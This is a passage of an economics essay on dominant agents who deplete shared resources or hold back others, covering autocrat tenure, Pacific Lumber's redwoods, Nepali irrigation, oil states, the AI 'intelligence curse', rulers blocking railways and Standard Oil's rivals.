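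Rulers who expect a short reign can also default on their debts, or print money and leave the inflation to their successors. A ruler who plans to stay has reason to promise not to do any of this, since people invest more when they feel secure. But an autocrat can overrule any judge who might enforce the promise, so it is never fully credible. Because of this commitment problem, even a patient ruler loses investment when subjects suspect that the reign will be short. Olson saw an advantage in hereditary monarchy because a king who cares about his heir's income has a reason to look beyond his own death, even though his son is very unlikely to be the most talented candidate.

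Elected leaders often hold power for less time than autocrats. Olson argues that they don't seize everything before leaving because a secure democracy has courts and laws they can't override. A short time horizon is most damaging when an agent has unchecked control.

### Whether longer reigns make property safer

*Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which Olson co-wrote, tested this idea across countries. It used how long an autocrat had already ruled as a stand-in for how long the autocrat expected to last. Coup records from 1948 to 1982 support this choice. An autocrat's risk of facing a coup attempt was 32% in the first year, 20% in the second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth.

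Clague and colleagues measured the security of property in six ways: two risk ratings sold to foreign investors, bankers' ratings of government debt, inflation, the black-market premium on foreign currency, and the fraction of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than as cash. People who don't trust contracts tend to keep cash. Longer-ruling autocrats did better on all six measures, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. When they instead followed the same countries over time, five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat's tenure lengthened.

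Tenure mattered much less for leaders who faced checks. For elected leaders and for autocrats whose legislatures had some power, longer time in office was associated with a significant improvement in only one measure for each group. The age of the democratic system seemed to matter more. Property was safest in long-lasting democracies, while countries that switched between systems often did worse in their democratic years.

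The main difficulty is reverse causation. An autocrat who protects property may stay in power longer because the economy does well. Clague and colleagues argued that there could also be a bias in the opposite direction, because insecure rulers can seize assets to pay the soldiers who keep them in power. They checked whether next year's tenure predicted property rights better than last year's, as reverse causation would suggest, and found no clear difference. The test is weak because the two figures differ by exactly two years during a reign, so they carry nearly the same information.

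They also predicted tenure from the ruler's age on taking power and the length of the previous autocrat's reign, neither of which good policy could have changed. But these two factors explained only 12% of the variation in tenure. Inflation was significantly lower under rulers with longer predicted tenure, but people kept significantly less of their money in banks, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Skilled rulers may also both last longer and govern better. When they controlled for the eventual length of each reign, as a rough measure of skill, the link with tenure stayed in the expected direction for five of the six measures. The study shows a fairly consistent association in autocracies, but not how much of it comes from time horizons.

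The 2009 operation against the FDLR in eastern Congo is better evidence on this point, because the rebels did not choose to shorten their time horizon. But it concerns only one armed group, which lost day-to-day control of the villages as well as the prospect of controlling them in future, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate.

### Reinvesting, leaving and passing on the damage

Even a patient owner may empty a fishery if it can earn more by investing the proceeds elsewhere. Under the usual rule, as Quaas summarizes it, the best stock for an owner depends on the market interest rate at which it can borrow or invest. So the discount rate in Clark's formula reflects what the owner could earn elsewhere as well as its impatience. Jeremy Cherfas, a science journalist who reported on the International Whaling Commission, could not understand why whalers were destroying their own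 livelihood until he read Clark. As he puts it, "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea", so a whaler can gain by hunting until no profit remains and then moving on to something else, such as tropical timber. A coastal village may have no such alternative. If a company that can earn 12% elsewhere controls the village's fishery, it may run down a stock that the villagers would have kept.

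An agent that expects to leave has a smaller effective stake, meaning the fraction of the group's loss that it will bear. For example, an owner might hold an entire forest but have to give it up in five years without compensation. If damage to the forest reduces income by the same amount every year forever, then at 4% interest the first five years account for only about 18% of the total loss in today's money, so the owner's effective stake is about 18%. If it can also push half of its losses onto lenders or taxpayers, its effective stake falls to about 9%. By the condition b > sL, it then gains from taking a dollar even if this costs the group $11.

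If the owner can sell the forest and buyers can see what condition the trees are in, damage lowers the price today, so even an owner with one year to live has reason to avoid it. But a ruler usually can't sell a country, and a minister can't sell a fishery. Clague and colleagues note that an insecure autocrat may instead spend the country's money preparing for a luxurious exile.

### Pacific Lumber

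The right to sell doesn't always protect a resource, because the buyer may want to liquidate it. According to Jones, in *Feeding Frenzy in the Redwoods*, Pacific Lumber, a northern California company that owned large tracts of old-growth redwoods, logged cautiously for about 120 years and had almost no debt. The advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor (1994) adds that the company's pension fund held $60 million more than it needed. This made the company attractive to anyone willing to turn its trees and pension money into cash.

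Charles Hurwitz's company Maxxam took over Pacific Lumber in 1985–86 for nearly $900 million, according to a Los Angeles Times (2008) column. Junk bonds, which pay high interest because they are risky, supplied $575 million of the debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Tale of Two Owners*. Jones puts the company's 1984 profit at $45 million and the yearly interest after the takeover at about $82 million. Logging at the old pace could not cover the interest. Pacific Lumber roughly doubled its output from the 1984 level, to 260–280 million board-feet a year, and much of the increase came from old growth. The Los Angeles Times' *Protecting Redwoods* (1988) reported that the company acknowledged cutting faster to raise cash for the bonds.

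Others shared the risks. Multinational Monitor says Hurwitz raided the pension fund almost immediately. The North Coast Journal reported in 2006 that Maxxam had loaded the takeover debt onto Pacific Lumber and never paid it down much, even though the company's operations and asset sales had brought in billions. Bondholders also stood to lose if the forest could not support the debt. By 2008 Pacific Lumber was in bankruptcy court.

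Maxxam also bought 62% of Kaiser Aluminum in 1988. *The Financial Wizard Behind Pacific Lumber* reports that it used $930 million in debt financing, so Maxxam did not simply pay for the purchase with money from logging redwoods.

*It Seems Like Charles Hurwitz Just Can't Catch a Break*, an article on a website bearing his name, says in his defense that the old company was mismanaged and that environmental restrictions later kept it from producing enough lumber to be profitable. The article may be right about the old management, at least if only timber counts. A forest close to its maximum size adds little wood each year, so in Clark's model even a perfectly patient owner would cut some of it. The doubled harvest therefore does not by itself prove waste. The interest bill is stronger evidence of a shortened horizon, because the company owed $82 million a year however slowly its redwoods grew.

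## When the dominant agent stops needing the others

Olson's stationary bandit protects people because it taxes what they produce. It has that incentive only while their work brings in money or saves it trouble. A ruler who strikes oil or an employer who buys machines can keep full control over people they no longer depend on.

### Sharing water in Nepal

Farmers near the source of an irrigation canal, called head-enders, can flood their own fields before any water reaches the tail-enders at the far end. Yet on many canals in Nepal, the head-enders let enough water through. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) analyzed this as a bargain over maintaining the canal that can leave both groups better off.

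Nepal's traditional canals start at headworks of mud, trees and stones, which divert water from the river and need frequent rebuilding. Suppose rebuilding takes 100 days of work each spring, and the head-end families can supply only 60. The other 40 must come from the tail-enders, who have no reason to help if they never get water. With a concrete dam that needs 20 days of upkeep, the head-end families would no longer need the tail-enders' labor.

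In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew on data from 231 Nepali systems, 183 run by farmers and 48 by government agencies. Most of the agency systems had metal gates and cement-lined canals, but only 11% of the agency systems reliably delivered enough water to the tail end, compared with 53% of the farmers' systems.

Those percentages compare two kinds of management, so they don't isolate the effect of a permanent dam. Farmers who run their own canal also write its rules and watch one another. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 systems, which controlled for size, terrain and the number of farmers. The farmer-run systems were still in better condition, supplied more water and produced bigger harvests.

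Ostrom found that irrigation systems with permanent headworks performed worse than those without, while systems with fully lined canals performed well. Lining keeps water from seeping away, so more of it reaches the tail end even if the head-enders don't share more. But permanent headworks save the labor that the head-enders needed their neighbors for.

Ostrom did not think permanent headworks must have this effect. She also blamed governments and donors for building them without first settling who had rights to the water. Water fees often didn't go toward running the canal whose users paid them, so the tail-enders could not make themselves useful by paying instead of working.

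*Cooperation and Asymmetries in Common-Pool Resources* (Halonen-Akatwijuka, 2025), a preliminary paper, models when a head-ender would keep a promise to share water equally. Each season, two farmers choose how much maintenance to do, and then the head-ender decides how much water to take, up to 75% in the paper's example. If the cost of maintenance rises with the cube of the work done, equal sharing and full maintenance can last if the head-ender gives next season at least 69% of the weight she gives this one. If the cost rises only with the power of 1.5, she must give it at least 74%, so a head-ender who gives it 70% would keep her promise only in the first case.

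Cheaper maintenance makes cooperation more valuable to both farmers, but it also makes cooperation harder. The tail-ender does more work, so the head-ender has more to gain by taking extra water and neglecting her own share of the upkeep. In the model, this effect outweighs the added value of cooperation. According to a summary from the International Association for the Study of the Commons (IASC, 2025), tail-enders would make the problem worse by offering to do more than half of the work. They can instead accept less water. On the second canal, an agreement that gives the head-ender 60% of the water would hold.

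The tail-ender's work is always useful in this model, but in practice permanent headworks may make most of it unnecessary, leaving him little to bargain with.

### States that live on oil

A government with large oil fields is in a similar position to head-enders with a concrete dam, because a small workforce, often employed by foreign companies, can produce most of its revenue. Ross's *Politics of the Resource Curse* traces the first published use of the term "resource curse" to a 1993 book by Richard Auty. Researchers have since looked for several kinds of political damage, including corruption and civil war, but they have argued longest about democracy.

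Michael Ross's earlier study, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he controlled for income and other factors. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for other commodities. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government tax lightly, buy support and pay for repression. He added that an oil economy can grow without moving many people into the jobs and education that tend to go with demands for democracy.

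But countries with oil may differ in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Perhaps weak states failed to develop other industries and so came to rely on oil and minerals. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed the same countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They asked whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on these resources, and how it might have developed without them. They found no sign that resources promoted dictatorship in the long run and, if anything, found that greater reliance on them went with more democracy.

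Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that this result holds for most of the period but not for its end. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and from about 1980 oil wealth was associated with fewer transitions to democracy. This explanation makes sense because oil can free a ruler from needing taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. However, democracy was also spreading quickly then in countries without oil, for reasons that may not have applied in the Gulf or central Africa. The evidence for a recent oil curse is reasonably good, but there is little support for a general law that oil produces dictatorship.

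Autocrats also differ in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog (2023) compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during an insurgency, so he had reason to buy off the population with schools and clinics.

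### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in 2025 that advanced AI could put most governments and large companies in the position of an oil state. They call this the intelligence curse. In their view, powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people's work brings in money and because people can threaten the organizations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

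A company that can run its business with AI would stop hiring, and a state that taxes AI companies would get little back from educating future workers. Drago and Laine consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers, and reply that this doesn't help if nobody has a reason to fund the schools. Corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If governments began to depend on AI for revenue the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be an early sign of the curse.

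Some writers expect AI to be worse than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. AI keeps improving and might also do the work of those soldiers and officials.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, which doesn't assume that any ruler or company wants to neglect people. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not function without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, people lose influence that came from being needed rather than from any law. Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its human staff may lose business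 to one that doesn't. The losses can also reinforce each other. For instance, people who earn less have less money for politics, and may then be unable to stop laws that reduce their income further.

### Does extra income change what a ruler does?

The ruler model from *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* can test part of this reasoning. Give the ruler an independent income of R, from oil or AI, on top of its taxes. It now chooses the tax rate T and public spending G to

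maximize R + T·Y(T, G) − G.

R does not depend on T or G, so it does not change the best choice of either. In the earlier example, where output is 12(1 − T)√G, the ruler still taxes at 50% and spends 2.25 on public goods, whether R is zero or a million. A school that raises tax revenue by more than it costs is a good investment whether the ruler is rich or poor. So the intelligence curse requires more than AI making a government rich, or even taxes on work becoming a tiny part of its budget.

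This result assumes that the ruler values an extra dollar as much when rich as when poor. In practice, a ruler with an income of 100 may not bother to run courts and tax offices for a surplus of 2.25. This is one plausible reason that oil states sometimes neglect their tax systems. But a ruler can hire someone to do the work, so I doubt that indifference to small sums explains a collapse in public investment. The stronger explanations for the curse involve some other change that comes with the new income.

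### When people's work is worth less

Suppose AI makes people's work less valuable, so that output becomes

Y = 12k(1 − T)√G,

where k is 1 before the change and smaller after it. The ruler's surplus from taxes, at the best rate of 50%, is 3k√G − G. This is largest when √G = 1.5k, so public spending is 2.25k² and the subjects keep 4.5k².

| Productivity, k | Public spending | Output | Subjects keep | Ruler keeps from taxes |
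| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 1/10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

When k halves, the subjects' income falls to a quarter of what it was. If the ruler had kept spending 2.25, their income would have fallen only by half. The rest of the loss comes from the ruler's decision to spend less on people who now yield less tax. The table is the same for every value of R.

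Conversely, AI that makes workers twice as productive would quadruple both public spending and the subjects' income, though the exact factor of four comes from the square root in the formula. The intelligence curse is therefore a prediction about AI that replaces people, and the same ruler could spend more on them while AI mostly helps them do their jobs.

### When machines compete with people

People can also lose out when their productivity hasn't changed. Suppose a town uses a certain amount of electricity to produce goods worth 100, and the ruler taxes half. A data center would produce only 60 with the same electricity, but the ruler owns it and keeps everything. If the ruler diverts the town's electricity to the data center, the ruler gains 60 and gives up 50 in tax, while total output falls by 40. This is the condition b > sL again, with a private gain of 60, a stake of one half and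 a loss to the town of 100. The ruler can gain by replacing people with less productive machines because it keeps a larger share of what the machines make.

Money can be scarce in the same way. At the ruler's usual choice, the last unit spent on public goods brings back one unit in tax. If a unit invested in data centers brings back 1.5, and the ruler can't borrow enough to do both, it cuts public spending from 2.25 to 1, and the subjects keep 3 instead of 4.5. This resembles the whaler who sells off the whales because timber pays better. The better investment causes the cut, but a large income from AI would help prevent it, because a richer ruler is less short of funds.

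### When people can no longer threaten

Independent income does matter if people can try to seize it. Suppose R is 100, and a revolt has a 10% chance of capturing all of it but costs the rebels 4 whether or not they win. Revolt is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to them, so a ruler who wants to prevent a revolt must give them at least 6. If R doubles, revolt is worth 20 − 4 = 16, so the ruler must give them at least 16. In this case a richer ruler treats people better, which fits what Eibl and Hertog say about Oman.

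Now suppose that surveillance and armed drones reduce the chance of success to 3%. With R at 100, people who revolt would win 3 on average and give up 4. The threat disappears, so the ruler stops the payment. Drago and Laine expect AI to have this effect in autocracies. They also note that a ruler who buys off the population during a crisis can go back to repression afterward. Their case is strongest here, because a selfish ruler who faces no threat has no reason to share anything, however large R is.

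### What might still protect people

Economists often reply to fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or cook ten meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. For each meal the machine cooks, it writes one fewer report. If the machine's owner instead trades the person half a report for each meal, the owner gains half a report per meal, and the person gets two and a half reports for an hour of cooking instead of the one they could have written.

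The gain exists because the machine's time is scarce. If the owner can run another copy for $2 an hour and each copy cooks ten meals in that time, no one will pay more than 20 cents a meal, and the person can earn at most $1 an hour. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model where computers can do all economically valuable work. In that model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows.

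People's share can fall without their living standard falling. Even $1 an hour might buy a good deal if machines have made most things cheap, but it won't buy much food if data centers and solar farms have pushed up the price of land. So although comparative advantage gives people a reason to expect some work, that work may not pay enough to live on.

Competition among AI suppliers helps in a different way. If several companies sell similar systems, none can charge much more than its costs, and customers get most of the benefit. This limits the R of any single company. But competition also makes it cheaper for employers to replace workers, and some of the profit may move to the owners of land, power plants or chip factories. Competition therefore does more for people who already have savings or property than for those who live on wages.

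People keep their votes and legal rights even if they aren't productive. Retired people in rich democracies receive pensions and medical care, and no government could easily take these away. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. The country was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found the oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after oil discoveries, but those that started out relatively democratic did not.

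Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that human officials and police carry out the law. That is true today, but it would no longer be if AI did most of the work of the economy and the state. Norway is an encouraging example, but its government still depended on its people in most other ways.

Property rights could also channel income from AI to people who don't work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of corporation that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Its owners could receive profits without being useful to it, but people who owned no shares would need some other claim to the income.

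Finally, whoever controls the income might choose to share it. If R is 1,000, a ruler who gives away just 2% of it provides the subjects with 20, more than the 15.19 that the best possible government could secure for them from their own work in the original example. Such a ruler wouldn't quickly lose out to less generous rivals either. If it reinvests the rest of its income and earns 10% a year, after 50 years it will be only about 9% poorer than a rival that gave nothing. But the subjects would have no way to make the ruler or its successors keep giving.

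## Harming others in order to stay dominant

The dominant agents described so far harmed others while trying to get something for themselves, such as fish, taxes or electricity. An agent may also use its own resources to make others poorer, even when it takes nothing from them, because a poorer rival is less able to replace it.

### When it pays to destroy a rival's resources

Suppose a dominant agent holds 80 units of resources and its only rival holds 20. They will fight over a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources. If the dominant agent first spends 5 units to destroy 10 of the rival's, it will have 75 units against 10, and its chance of winning will rise from 80% to about 88%.

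If the prize is separate from these resources, such as an oil field or control of a state, the dominant agent gains from the attack when the prize is worth more than about 61 units, because the extra 8.2 percentage points are then worth more than the 5 units it loses. In the stake condition, b > sL, the total loss L is 15 units and the dominant agent's share of it, s, is one third.

If the prize is only the resources that remain, the attack leaves the agent worse off. The agent expects 80% of 100 units (80) without the attack and 88% of 85 units (75) with it. Under this rule, an agent's expected winnings always equal the resources it brings to the contest, so it gains nothing by shrinking the rival's.

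The weaker agent wouldn't gain from the same strategy. If it spent 5 units to destroy 10 of the dominant agent's, it would give up a quarter of its own resources to remove an eighth of its opponent's, and its chance of winning would fall from 20% to under 18%. Two agents with 50 units each would need a prize worth 170 to justify the same attack. So in this contest, an agent that is already well ahead has the strongest incentive to destroy its opponent's resources.

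### Rulers who block development

In the contest, the dominant agent is never completely safe while its rival has anything left, but a real ruler may be safe and then has no reason to keep others poor. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who lets the economy grow or blocks growth, depending on how secure the ruler is.

In each period, the ruler can adopt a free improvement that multiplies output by α. This could be a new technology or a reform such as secure property rights. The ruler taxes output, so it wants output to rise. But citizens can then replace the ruler, and any new ruler would adopt the improvement. The cost of replacing the ruler depends partly on luck.

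The average cost of replacing the ruler, as a fraction of output, is μ if the ruler has adopted the improvement and γμ if not. The ruler is more secure when μ is high. If γ is above 1, adopting the improvement makes the ruler easier to remove. Acemoglu and Robinson give several reasons why adoption might have this effect. A new industry can enrich the ruler's competitors. Unrest may appear in unfamiliar places, so the army has to cover more ground. And a ruler who rose to power under the old conditions may be less suited to the new ones.

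With the probability distributions they chose, the ruler's chance of staying in power is

½ + μ if it adopts the improvement, and

½ + γμ − (α − 1) if it blocks it,

with neither chance able to go below 0 or above 1. The term α − 1 appears because citizens who remove a blocking ruler also get the improvement. The ruler's future income is proportional to output, so it blocks the improvement when the second chance is more than α times the first.

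The table shows the ruler's choice for an improvement that raises output by 10%, with γ equal to 3.

| Ruler's security, μ | Chance of survival if it adopts | That chance × 1.1 | Chance of survival if it blocks | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 40% | Adopts |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.66 | 70% | Blocks |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.99 | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 100% | Adopts |

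The ruler blocks when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41. Below that range, citizens can easily replace a ruler who refuses to improve anything. Above it, the ruler is almost sure to survive the change and would like the extra tax revenue. In between, the ruler is fairly safe as long as nothing changes. (The paper also gives a shorter formula for blocking, which overlooks the 100% limit and so wrongly predicts that a ruler with μ at 0.45 would block. The main result survives this slip.)

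Whether a ruler blocks an improvement also depends on how much it would raise output. With γ at 3, any ruler, however secure, adopts an improvement that raises output by more than about 30%. A ruler also never blocks a change that doesn't make the ruler easier to remove. The model therefore explains why a ruler might resist modest gains that come with upheaval, but not why one would resist every kind of growth.

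A ruler with other income, such as oil or AI revenue, is more likely to block an improvement, because it loses that income if it loses power. In the last section, this revenue didn't change the ruler's spending because the ruler received it regardless of its choices. At a μ of 0.07, the ruler in the table's example adopts the improvement, since 1.1 × 57% is more than 61%. Now suppose the ruler also collects land rents that equal its existing taxes and don't rise with the improvement. Adopting is then worth 2.1 × 57%, or 1.20, and blocking is worth 2 × 61%, or 1.22, so the ruler blocks. The rents correspond to the separate prize in the contest.

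A foreign enemy can give a ruler more reason to modernize. If a backward country is easier to invade, the ruler may lose power by blocking modernization.

### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson used the model to interpret the uneven spread of industry in nineteenth-century Europe. They cite the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. Between 1800 and 1860, output per person rose from 16 to 64 in Britain, but only from 7 to 11 in Austria-Hungary and from 6 to 8 in Russia.

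The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railroad "lest revolution might come into the country." Russian officials under Nicholas I similarly feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities, that railways would help them move around, and that schools would produce opponents of the monarchy. After losing the Crimean War, Russia freed its serfs and began building railways on a large scale. The industrial growth that followed brought unrest in the cities and, in 1905, a revolution, so the earlier fears had some basis.

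Britain's landowners didn't resist industry, and Acemoglu and Robinson think this was because they felt secure. The House of Lords protected their interests, and they gave up power slowly enough to keep much of it for another century. Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, were hostile to industry in the first half of the nineteenth century but later formed an alliance with industrialists. German industrial output per person rose more than fivefold between 1860 and 1913. In Japan, the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 convinced the elite that the country had to modernize or risk foreign domination. The elite entrusted much of the new industry to a few families close to the government, which limited the danger from newly rich outsiders.

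These cases are better evidence that rulers feared change than that rulers block it most often when they are moderately secure. Nobody measured how secure each elite was, and it is easy to call the British landowners secure once we know they survived. The model can also explain the same event in more than one way. Russia's defeat in Crimea made the foreign threat more obvious, but it probably also weakened the tsar at home, and either could explain the reforms. Acemoglu and Robinson describe these interpretations as speculative.

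Leonida, Patti and Navarra (2012), in *Testing the political replacement effect*, looked for the pattern in data on 102 countries from 1980 to 2005. They reported strong support for the predicted relationship between political competition and market-oriented reform. Using a large sample avoids the problem of hand-picked cases, but market reforms are only one of the changes the model covers, and countries with different levels of political competition also differ in many other ways.

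### Three reasons for a ruler to cause waste

Fear of losing power is one of three motives for inefficient policy that Acemoglu set out in his lectures *Success and Failure of Nations* (2012). The other two are raising revenue and making inputs, especially labor, cheaper.

Suppose a ruler owns estates with 100 workers, each paid 10. A proposed factory would make a profit of 300, but its hiring would push up wages on the estates from 10 to 12, which would cost the ruler 200. A ruler who cared only about taxes would let the factory open and take perhaps half of the profit, or 150. But a ruler who also counts the estates' income would block the factory, because 150 in tax doesn't make up for 200 in higher wages.

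If the ruler could tax the factory at 70%, the ruler would collect 210 and let the factory open. But a ruler who fears being overthrown might still block it, because the owner would have 90 left to spend on soldiers or newspapers.

Acemoglu ranked revenue as the least harmful motive and political survival as the most harmful. A ruler who wants revenue needs other people to have some income. One who wants cheap labor objects only to businesses that compete for workers. But a ruler worried about losing power may see any independent wealth as a danger, even wealth the ruler could tax heavily. This ranking doesn't always hold. The FDLR rebels in eastern Congo wanted goods rather than political control when they raided their former villages, and they did a great deal of harm.

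### Why the two sides don't make a deal

When a ruler makes a country poorer by blocking an improvement, the people who would gain from it often can't strike a deal to pay the ruler to allow it. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the rights, if they can bargain freely and enforce their contracts. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains that deals between a ruler and its subjects often fail because the state normally enforces contracts, and nobody can make the state keep its own.

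In a simplified version of his model, a ruler earns 10 a year from a mine. The ruler's subjects can produce 20 in hidden workshops or 100 in open businesses, where the ruler can seize everything. Because they expect the ruler to seize it, they stay in the hidden workshops, and total income is 30 instead of 110.

Both sides would be better off if the subjects worked openly and paid 30 in tax. The ruler would have 40 a year and the subjects 70. But once the subjects have produced the 100, the ruler can take all of it.

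Alternatively, the ruler could step down in return for a yearly pension of 40. But once it has given up its army, the subjects can stop paying. Acemoglu showed that an efficient deal is possible if either side can bind itself. Here neither side can, because the ruler could also break a promise of restraint while it holds power.

This is also why people who would profit from a new industry can't easily buy the ruler's permission. They won't have most of the money until the industry exists, and by then they may be strong enough to remove the ruler instead of paying. If they borrow the money and pay in advance, the ruler can keep it and block the industry anyway.

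Repeated dealings can help, because a ruler that breaks a promise loses future income. If the ruler seizes everything this year, it gets 110, but its subjects go back into hiding and it gets only 10 in each later year. Keeping the promise is worth more if the ruler values next year's income at least 70% as much as this year's. A ruler that values it at 95% would keep the promise if its position were secure. But a 30% chance of losing power each year lowers that value to about 67%, which is below the threshold, so the ruler seizes everything.

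More productive subjects can make the problem worse. If open businesses produce 200 a year instead of 100, and the tax remains 30, the ruler has more to seize and must value next year's income at 85% or more of this year's to keep its word. In Acemoglu's model, a tax that wastes potential output by discouraging investment can therefore help preserve the agreement, because it keeps output low enough that the ruler isn't tempted to seize it.

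Political institutions can sometimes substitute for a binding promise. Prussia held 17 of the 58 votes in the German Empire's federal council, enough for its conservative elite to block most laws it disliked, so the Junkers didn't have to rely on the industrialists' goodwill. But this kind of protection can harm everyone else. Japan copied Prussia's constitution, which kept a small elite in charge and gave the military sweeping powers.

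### Raising rivals' costs

A dominant company can also gain by making its competitors less productive. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that making production more expensive for competitors can work better than predatory pricing, which means selling at a loss until smaller firms close and then raising the price. A large firm that uses predatory pricing loses money faster than its smaller competitors do, and it may never earn the losses back. When competitors' costs rise, they sell less, so the dominant firm can raise its price or win customers immediately, even if no competitor closes.

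Suppose a product sells for $200, and the dominant firm sells 60 of every 100 units. It persuades the government to adopt a technical standard with no real benefit. Complying costs the dominant firm $1 per unit and its small competitors $3. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own costs. If it keeps its output constant, Salop and Scheffman's formula gives

rise in price = rise in small firms' costs ÷ (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)).

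Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εₛ are elasticities. When the price rises by 1%, buyers' purchases fall by ε% and small firms' supply rises by εₛ%. If ε is 0.5 and εₛ is 2.5, the price rises by two thirds of the small firms' extra cost, or $2.

If we ignore small changes in sales, the dominant firm gains $60, its competitors lose $40 and buyers pay $200 more. Together they lose $180, the cost of complying with a useless standard. If buyers could easily switch to another product, the price would rise by less, and the dominant firm might lose too.

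Wages can work the same way. Salop and Scheffman cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of the *Pennington* case, in which an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small, labor-intensive firms more than large ones that relied on machines. A dominant firm may also try to cut competitors off from something they need. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, Alcoa allegedly made contracts in 1914 under which electric utilities would withhold power from other aluminum producers.

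Standard Oil is the best-known example. According to Crane's *Were Standard Oil's Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, railroads gave the company rebates on its own shipments from 1868 and, in some later years, also paid it "drawbacks" on oil shipped by its competitors. If a competitor paid a railroad $1 to ship a barrel and the railroad passed 20 cents of it to Standard, the competitor was helping to fund the company trying to displace it.

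Granitz and Klein (1996), in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"*, argue that the railroads helped Standard Oil because it policed their cartel. The railroads had agreed on how much of the oil traffic each would carry, and Standard moved its own shipments between them to keep the shares stable. In return, the railroads helped it acquire refineries and keep new ones out.

Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* objects that the most notorious scheme, the South Improvement Company, never took effect, and that railroads gave rebates to shippers of many goods. The second point is a fair defense of the rebates, since large, regular shipments may have been cheaper to carry, but it is a weaker defense of payments on other companies' oil. Standard's size, its efficiency and the railroads' help reinforced one another, so the historical record doesn't show clearly how much the higher costs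 imposed on competitors added to its dominance or to the price of oil.

### Wanting to be ahead

Some agents may value being ahead for its own sake. An agent that cares only about its rank has no reason to attack when it holds 80 units and its rival holds 20, because it is already first. But an agent that wants the largest possible lead would spend 5 units to destroy 10 of its rival's even if it expected no future contest, since its lead would grow from 60 to 65. It would also reject a free gain of 10 units if its rival would gain 15.

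Even this agent need not cause waste if the two can make an enforceable deal. The rival could hand over 2.5 units instead of losing 10, leaving 82.5 against 17.5. The lead would again be 65, but neither agent would have destroyed anything. But no deal is possible if both agents care only about being ahead of the other, because anything that increases one's lead makes the other worse off.

People seem to care about their relative position. In a 1998 survey, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income, though the choice was hypothetical and they gave up no real money.

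In a 2001 experiment by Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald, players could pay real money to destroy part of other players' earnings. Most did so, and richer players tended to lose more. This is good evidence that people will pay to harm others, but some players may have been trying to correct what they saw as an unfair distribution. It is weaker evidence on whether people at the top will pay to keep others below them.

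A ruler could block a railway either because it wants a bigger lead or because it fears losing power, so its motive is hard to tell from its behavior. The motives should be easier to distinguish when the ruler feels safe, since a ruler driven by fear would then let others prosper, while one that cared about its lead would still hold them back. Britain's landowners let industrialists grow rich even though industrialization lowered the value of land. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right that the landowners felt secure, this suggests that they cared less about keeping their economic lead than about keeping power.

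## Why the other agents may be unable to stop it

An agent that would gain by depleting a shared resource may still leave it alone if the others can punish it later. To do that, the others must be able to withhold or destroy something the agent would miss, and they usually have to act together. Both can be difficult when the agent is dominant.

### How large a threat has to be

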